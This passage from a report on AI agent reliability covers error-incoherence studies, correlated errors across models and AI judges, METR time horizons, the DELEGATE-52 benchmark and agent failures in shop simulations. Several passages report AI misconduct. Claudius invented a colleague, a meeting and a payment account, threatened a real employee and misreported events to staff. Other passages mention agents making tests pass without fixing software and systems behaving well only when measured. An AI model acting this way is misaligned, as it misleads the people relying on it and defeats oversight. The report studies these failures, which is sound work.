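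The small networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned to copy a simple program that moves downhill on a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps using its own predictions, so an early mistake affected every later step.

Error-incoherence rose with the number of reasoning tokens, agent actions or optimiser steps. On the science questions, it rose at almost the same rate and from almost the same level in Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones made fewer errors. In software repair, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every new sample, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

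The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted the knowledge questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their squared bias shrank faster than their variance. This pattern was clearer in the small networks, where bias fell much faster than variance as they grew.

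A critic pointed out that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of knowledge questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that larger size does not reliably make errors more consistent. The data support that modest claim about size, but they don't show that larger models are generally more incoherent.

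**Combined answers.** The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory, and bias did not change. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging four answers reduces error-incoherence from 50% to 20%, and averaging 32 reduces it to 3%. The half that comes from bias remains. Averaging works for questions but often not for agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

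### Length or difficulty?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between reasoning length and inconsistent errors. One critic called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that mistakes vary.

However, more mistakes do not necessarily mean more error-incoherence. If an agent passes a software test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. If the agent's pass rate drops from 80% to 20%, it makes four times as many errors, but its error-incoherence also drops from 80% to 20%. Difficulty could still explain the rise in error-incoherence if long tasks contain fewer tests that the agent always fails and more that it fails only sometimes.

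The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by comparing attempts at the same question or task. They split the answers to each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each software task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was about the same in both halves.

This comparison deals with differences between questions but does not show that long reasoning causes varied errors. Another critic suggested that a short argument may make only one option look plausible, while long arguments can be made for several. The effect would then come from the questions and not from a weakness in the models. A run may also be long because the model has already gone wrong. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every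 model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run is therefore a reason to try again and compare the results, but limiting how long an agent reasons would not necessarily make its errors more consistent.

### The meaning of "incoherent"

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence". In everyday speech, an incoherent agent is confused and achieves little. By the study's measure, a model that hardly ever goes wrong can have an error-incoherence of 99.9% (if its variance is 0.001 and its squared bias is 0.000001), while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0%.

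Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He thought the nearly perfect model would be much better off than one with steady errors, because if it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, it would not do so consistently across copies or over time. Another author agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The researchers then revised their blog post to clarify that they had measured the makeup of the errors, not their frequency.

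Error-incoherence compares separate runs, so it can't show whether the mistakes within one run are consistent with each other. An agent might methodically pursue one wrong goal on Monday and a different wrong goal on Tuesday. Its errors would vary between runs, but the person who delegated Monday's task would still have an agent working steadily toward the wrong goal.

### Accidents or wrong goals

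In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics replied that failing for lack of ability is different from pursuing a wrong goal. A small network that stops short of the lowest point has a large bias, but it isn't heading for a different point. How quickly its bias shrinks may therefore be weak evidence of whether a highly capable system would pursue something its developers don't want. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. He also argued that the framework covers a system that secretly works towards its own goal,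 because consistently reaching an outcome people don't want would count as bias. This holds only if the system acts on its goal during the test, since one that behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it would show no such bias.

Critics also noted that AI companies are working hard to make agents pursue goals steadily over long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are trying to reduce errors overall and are not specifically targeting the balance between bias and variance in the remaining errors.

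The experiments only weakly support the forecast. They show that in mid-2025, when models failed at long tasks with a clear right answer, another attempt often failed differently or succeeded. But the tasks gave the models little opportunity to reveal a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals were not meaningfully wrong for these tasks, and they worry that errors from badly chosen goals could dominate elsewhere. One example would be an agent that has learned to make tests pass instead of fixing the software. Their forecast leaves out such cases, and they conclude that research on them has become relatively more important.

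Like an average success rate, error-incoherence also says nothing about harm, so a few steady but dangerous failures can disappear among many scattered slips.

Newer agents don't all fit the forecast either. On the 50 computer-use tasks in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra failed 32 of 250 runs, and 30 of those failures were on six tasks that it never completed. Its error-incoherence, counting only success and failure, was 5%. GPT-5.2 failed much less consistently on business tasks. About 72% of its failures were on tasks that it completed at least once in 20 attempts. The tasks differ too much to compare the two models fairly, but the results show that most of an agent's failures can be either consistent or random.

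### Mistakes that a model repeats

Errors on factual questions may become more consistent as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked nine Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer, perhaps in different words, in its most likely response and in all 15 random samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

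These results match what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions, where the varying part of the error also shrank faster than the consistent part as models grew. They also make asking again a less reliable way to check an answer. One common method of detecting errors measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. It had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is mostly no better than chance.

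A different model may catch errors that the first one keeps making. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added signals from inside a second model to their error detector, it became better at finding self-consistent errors in every model they tested.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

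A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. For another 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

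The 60% is compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because two models may seldom get the same question wrong but often give the same wrong answer when they do. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly.

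Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because a well-written wrong option attracts people as well as models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

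No vote can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%. Some of the 17 problems may be faulty, since benchmarks often contain errors. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, the rate was 12.7%.

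Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous enough to divide people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

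Choosing models that differ from one another makes their majority answers slightly more reliable. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure produced about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

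### One model checking another

When one model checks another's work, the dangerous cases are those in which both accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and give a formula for how often it happens:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims:

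| False claims the checker accepts | Error correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the first model's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |

The correlations used here, 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. In this example, a checker from another family helps, but a checker from the same family with half the error rate helps slightly more. Their measurements suggest that family matters even less in practice. Across 15 open models, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them when judgements were read one way, and 8.4% within and 8.9% between when they were read another way. Individual pairs ranged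 from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a checker should consider its accuracy on the kind of work in question before considering who made it.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't expose the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers look the same as when both models are right.

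Shared errors also distort the scores AI judges give. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrates stronger ones. A company that uses a model to measure how often its agents fail may get a low failure rate partly because the judge shares the agents' weaknesses.

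Most of these studies used short questions or single claims. Two agents writing long reports can go wrong in many more ways, so they will seldom produce the same wrong sentence, but they could still misread the request in the same way. A checker that sees the first agent's work may also find it persuasive. Reviewers of coding agents became more confident after seeing a plausible solution that then failed. Disagreement between two models is a good reason for a person to look more closely. When the models agree and a mistake would be costly, it is safer to add a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as comparing the agent's total with the bank statement.

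## How errors build up over long delegated work

In a long job, an agent can build hours of work on an early mistake, and every new step is another chance to go wrong. Anyone who delegates such a job needs to know how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as the work gets longer.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, however much it has already done. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to tests in which agents attempted tasks of different lengths. He measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over each further stretch of the same length:

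S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

S(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task of length t. T is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to finish two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

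If T is the length of task an agent completes half the time (its 50% horizon), the length it can complete with success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). In November 2026, the 50% horizon of the best public models reached 27 hours. The formula then gives 80% success at about 8.7 hours and 90% at 4.1 hours. Someone who could accept only one failure in 100 jobs would have to keep to tasks that take a skilled person about 23 minutes or less.

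Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would mean that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. Recovery makes a large difference. For example, an agent with a 93.3% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step job half the time. If a test catches every failed step and the agent can retry it once with the same chance of success, it completes the job 95.6% of the time. A retry helps much less when the agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

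### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measurement, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against human time, plotted on a logarithmic scale, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

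A time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times professionals who are new to each project, so someone who knew the project might finish a two-hour task sooner. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could solve them separately. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

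From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In March 2025, the best model's horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

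Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact length. By early 2026, METR's older tasks were too easy for the best models. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older tasks, and the November report added much longer ones.

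The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so if the measured horizon were 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

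Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on the messier ones.

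### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. The gap was larger for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the formula predicts 44 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with 3.1 times in the formula. If their measured ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours.

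Success therefore seems to fall quickly at first and more slowly later. One way to describe such a curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls with length if κ is below 1. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that another researcher's fits gave a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Zhao also quotes Ord's conclusion in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

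The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the fits give:

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The bottom row is therefore an extrapolation, and the true figure could lie outside it.

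People's success also falls more slowly than a constant failure rate implies. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would complete only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours), but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord points out that the data also combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

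A mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect on an agent's curve. Suppose the agent has a half-life of four hours on the harder half of its tasks and 40 hours on the easier half. Its average success rate falls by 28% over the first four hours, but by only 7% between 40 and 44 hours, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The curve makes the agent look safer the longer it works, although its failure rate on each task never changes.

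METR's tasks vary in difficulty for AI even when they take people a similar amount of time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. Its time horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether it will complete a particular two-hour job. Length is an especially poor guide to difficulty among short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks.

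Zhao proves that a curve based on one run per task can't show that the failure rate falls during the work, because a mixture of tasks with constant or rising rates could produce the same curve. Repeated runs provide more information, since two runs of the same task usually have the same outcome if tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's data, the horizon for a single success is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding four times out of four. Zhao's formula converts this ratio to an exponent of about 1.6 within a task, which would mean that the failure rate rises as the agent works.

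That conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. If the same happens in ordinary work, an agent given Monday's and Tuesday's work together may do Monday's work worse than if it had been given only that.

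### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Time horizons measure whether an agent completes a task, but much office work consists of editing the same document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research simulated such work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each contains a real document, five to ten possible edits and some related files that the edits don't require.

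Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers made every edit reversible. In one environment, the first instruction is to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge them back into a single file in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original accounts, so the researchers can check the result against them.

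Each instruction goes to the model in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The model receives only the latest version of the document, so it cannot detect what was lost in earlier sessions. Ten round trips make 20 interactions.

For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that scores how closely two documents match in meaning. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

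Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. After 20 interactions, the documents had lost half of their content on average, counting both missing and wrong content. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25%. They call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python programming was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) were ready. In about 80% of combinations of model and domain, the documents lost at least a fifth of their content.

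### What the first round trip predicts

If every round trip destroyed the same share of the remaining document as the first did, the final score would be the first score raised to the tenth power. The last column of the table shows this forecast.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Forecast for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
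| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored within one point of each other after the first round trip but finished up to 16 points apart. GPT-5 started slightly ahead of Kimi and ended far behind it. The forecast was about 7 points too low for GPT-5 and 25 points too low for Kimi, so no single correction would have fixed both.

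Early scores still distinguish strong models from weak ones. Across all 19 models, the ranking after two interactions closely matches the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Users can therefore rule out a poor model with a short trial, but they can't use one to choose between two similar models or to predict how much of a document will stay intact.

All the models did better than the forecast, partly because the edits repeat. Each document has only five to ten edits, so later round trips often use one that the model has already made. In a separate experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 make the same edit in all ten round trips, and its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. Each new kind of edit seems to bring its own errors, so an employee who makes a different request every day might see more errors than the models made in the benchmark.

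Another reason may be that some documents are more fragile than others and suffer most of their damage early. The losses slowed but didn't stop. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 lost about 27 points in the first 20 and another 14 in the next 80.

### Sudden losses behind smooth averages

Average scores fell smoothly, but most individual documents came through some round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for between 81% and 97% of the total loss, depending on the model.

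The table shows how many runs had at least one critical failure. The forecast assumes that the chance of a critical failure is the same in every round trip as in the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | Forecast for 20 | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 78% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.5% | 61.3% | 87% | 87% |
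| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 80% | 93% |

Stronger models had critical failures later and less often. Smaller errors made up about 14–19% of the total loss for the three best models, compared with 3–5% for the three weakest. The table also helps explain why GPT-5 fell behind Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 had fewer critical failures than Kimi K2.5 in the first round trip but more by the end, and it lost more of the document to them.

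Few of Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were close to its average score of 80.9. About 62% of its runs had no critical failure. The other 38% lost roughly 50 points each in such failures, before any later recovery. A user would therefore find many documents nearly intact and some half ruined, rather than a fifth of every document lost.

Sudden losses also make spot checks less informative. If every edit did a little damage, a user could find some by carefully checking any one edit. With sudden losses, the user could check several edits, find nothing wrong and stop checking before the edit that ruins the document.

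Laban and colleagues looked for features that make an edit risky. GPT-5.2 did worse when it had to reorganise a whole document, for example by splitting and merging files, than when it had to change pieces of text. It also did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured files. Its average score fell from 94.0% on edits that needed one kind of operation to 82.6% on those that needed five. But these features predict individual results poorly. The strongest correlation between any one operation and the score was −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation.

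### Missing content and wrong content

A user may notice that a list has become shorter, but a changed figure in a complete list is easier to miss. To separate these two kinds of error, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as ingredients or accounting entries. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. For example, if a recipe keeps nine of its ten ingredients and scores 70%, deletion accounts for 10 of the 30 lost points and corruption for the other 20.

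Deletion caused 70–73% of the damage by weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22–27% of the damage by the two Claude 4.6 models. A second analysis sorted individual failures by type and found a smaller difference, with deletion making up 28–43% of each model's failures. By either count, when the best models make errors, they mostly get content wrong without deleting it. Their errors are rarer than those of weak models, but harder to see.

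Asking another model whether the document is still correct may not help much. GPT-5.4's ratings of how well documents had survived correlated at 0.63 with the comparison programs' scores, falling to 0.47 when the document and its original were similar in length, as they often are after corruption. AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents because these looked much like the originals.

### Document size, extra files and tools

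GPT-5.4 damaged longer documents more. In a test on documents of different sizes from five domains, it scored 91.4 after 20 interactions on those of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. The gap between short and long documents widened with more round trips, which Laban and colleagues describe as compounding. But ten times as many round trips made the effect of size only about five times as large, so the damage didn't accelerate.

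Irrelevant files had a similar effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score only from 94.3 to 94.7 after two interactions, but raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Across the four GPT models tested, the final gain was between 3 and 8 points. A short trial would therefore have given little indication of how much irrelevant files can lower the final score.

In the main test, models had to write out the edited files in full, which gave them many chances to change something by accident. The researchers expected tools might help, since a program can change one line and leave the others alone. They gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code.

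| Model | Final score without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

All four models did worse with tools. They had to process two to five times as much text, and they still rewrote many files directly instead of editing them with code. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. Using tools hurt the newer models less, so the disadvantage may disappear as models improve. Laban and colleagues say that their setup was not a state-of-the-art agent, and commercial agents with better editing tools might get different results.

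### How far the results apply

The method works only if the models really attempt each edit, since a model that returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. An AI judge examined 12,409 steps and found that the models fully or partly carried out the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% they carried out only part of it. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. In the worst-scoring group, about 8% of the instructions were impossible to follow because earlier errors had damaged the relevant content.

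Each score covers both an edit and its reversal, so it can't show which of the two went wrong. People seldom ask an agent to undo everything it has just done, and each reversal gives the model another chance to damage the document, so ten ordinary edits might do less harm than ten round trips. Other features of the test, such as short documents and unambiguous instructions, make it easier than real work. The benchmark also covers only edits with one correct result, so it can't test a request to make a report more persuasive.

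The newest GPT model in the study, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and later models will probably do better. It finished at 71.5, up from 14.7 for GPT-4o, which dates from November 2024. But even rare losses can be serious when nobody looks at the document between edits. The simulated users never compared a new version with the old one or went back to an earlier copy. An office that does both can limit the damage from a bad edit to the work done since the last good copy, if a person or program notices the change.

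## Kinds of failure found in controlled tests

People who check an agent's work need some idea of what to look for. An office that expects wrong totals will recalculate them, but it probably won't check whether the supplier's contact person exists. Researchers have given agents whole jobs in controlled settings, and some of the failures were ones that few people would think to check for.

### Three tests of whether a failure is unexpected

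Strange failures are easy to remember, so it helps to have some way of judging how unexpected they really were.

Under the list test, a failure is unexpected if no earlier list of failure types includes it. Such lists are already long; *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gathered more than sixty named categories from 27 papers. The result also depends on how broad the categories are. For example, "invents information" covers both a wrong postcode and an imaginary colleague, but someone prepared for wrong postcodes may still be misled into thinking the colleague exists.

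Under the human test, a failure is unexpected if a person doing the same job would hardly ever fail that way. Most people who supervise agents have habits they learned for supervising other people, so they are likely to miss these failures. A proper comparison requires people to do the same job under the same conditions as the agent.

Under the forecast test, a failure is unexpected if people who were asked beforehand did not predict it. The predictions have to be on record, because almost any failure seems obvious afterwards.

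Few studies have collected everything these tests require, so applying them often takes judgement.

### Shops run by models

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model manages a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the machine well in its best attempt. In its shortest attempt, it could not stock its products and started looking for a support team that did not exist. It emailed an "executive team" about an imminent collapse, then gave formal notice that the business was closing. A human shopkeeper might also give up, but would know that announcing a closure doesn't stop the fees. When the fees continued, the model sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

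Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested the idea in a real shop. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the testing company Andon Labs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves when it asked.

Many of Claudius's mistakes were ordinary business errors. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

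Other mistakes were stranger. For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series.

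The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees replied that a language model can't do that, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place. According to these notes, someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

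Under the human test, the bad pricing is unremarkable, but the imaginary colleague and meeting are clearly unexpected, even though no human ran the same shop for comparison. The list test is less clear. People already knew that language models invent facts, but only a fairly specific entry on a list would have prepared a shop owner for invented meetings. Anthropic published no advance predictions, so the forecast test can't be applied. The company also doesn't know what triggered the episode, so it's hard to say when something similar might happen again.

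Anthropic later ran a second phase with a newer model and gave Claudius an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, that set goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reports that the store made money, direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. Its headline also mentions the AI "debating eternal transcendence". Anthropic changed the model and the management structure together, so it's unclear from these results which change helped.

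Agents still have difficulty running a shop well. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on managing a network of vending machines, where stock in the warehouse can't be sold until someone makes a paid visit to load it. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules.

### Office and freelance work

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a small simulated software company. Agents browse its websites, write code and message colleagues played by other language models. Each task has several checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025). The best agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself.

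*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July rate, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Agents also do fairly well at some real office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on jobs that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They held the models to the same standards as their own staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%.

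These scores give little information about the kinds of failure. A client whose agent fails 84 of 100 freelance projects still needs to know whether the results are unfinished, ugly or subtly wrong. Partial credit at least shows how far an agent got. To apply the human test, researchers would have to compare the agents' rejected work with the faults in human freelancers' work.

### Agents with real tools and several users

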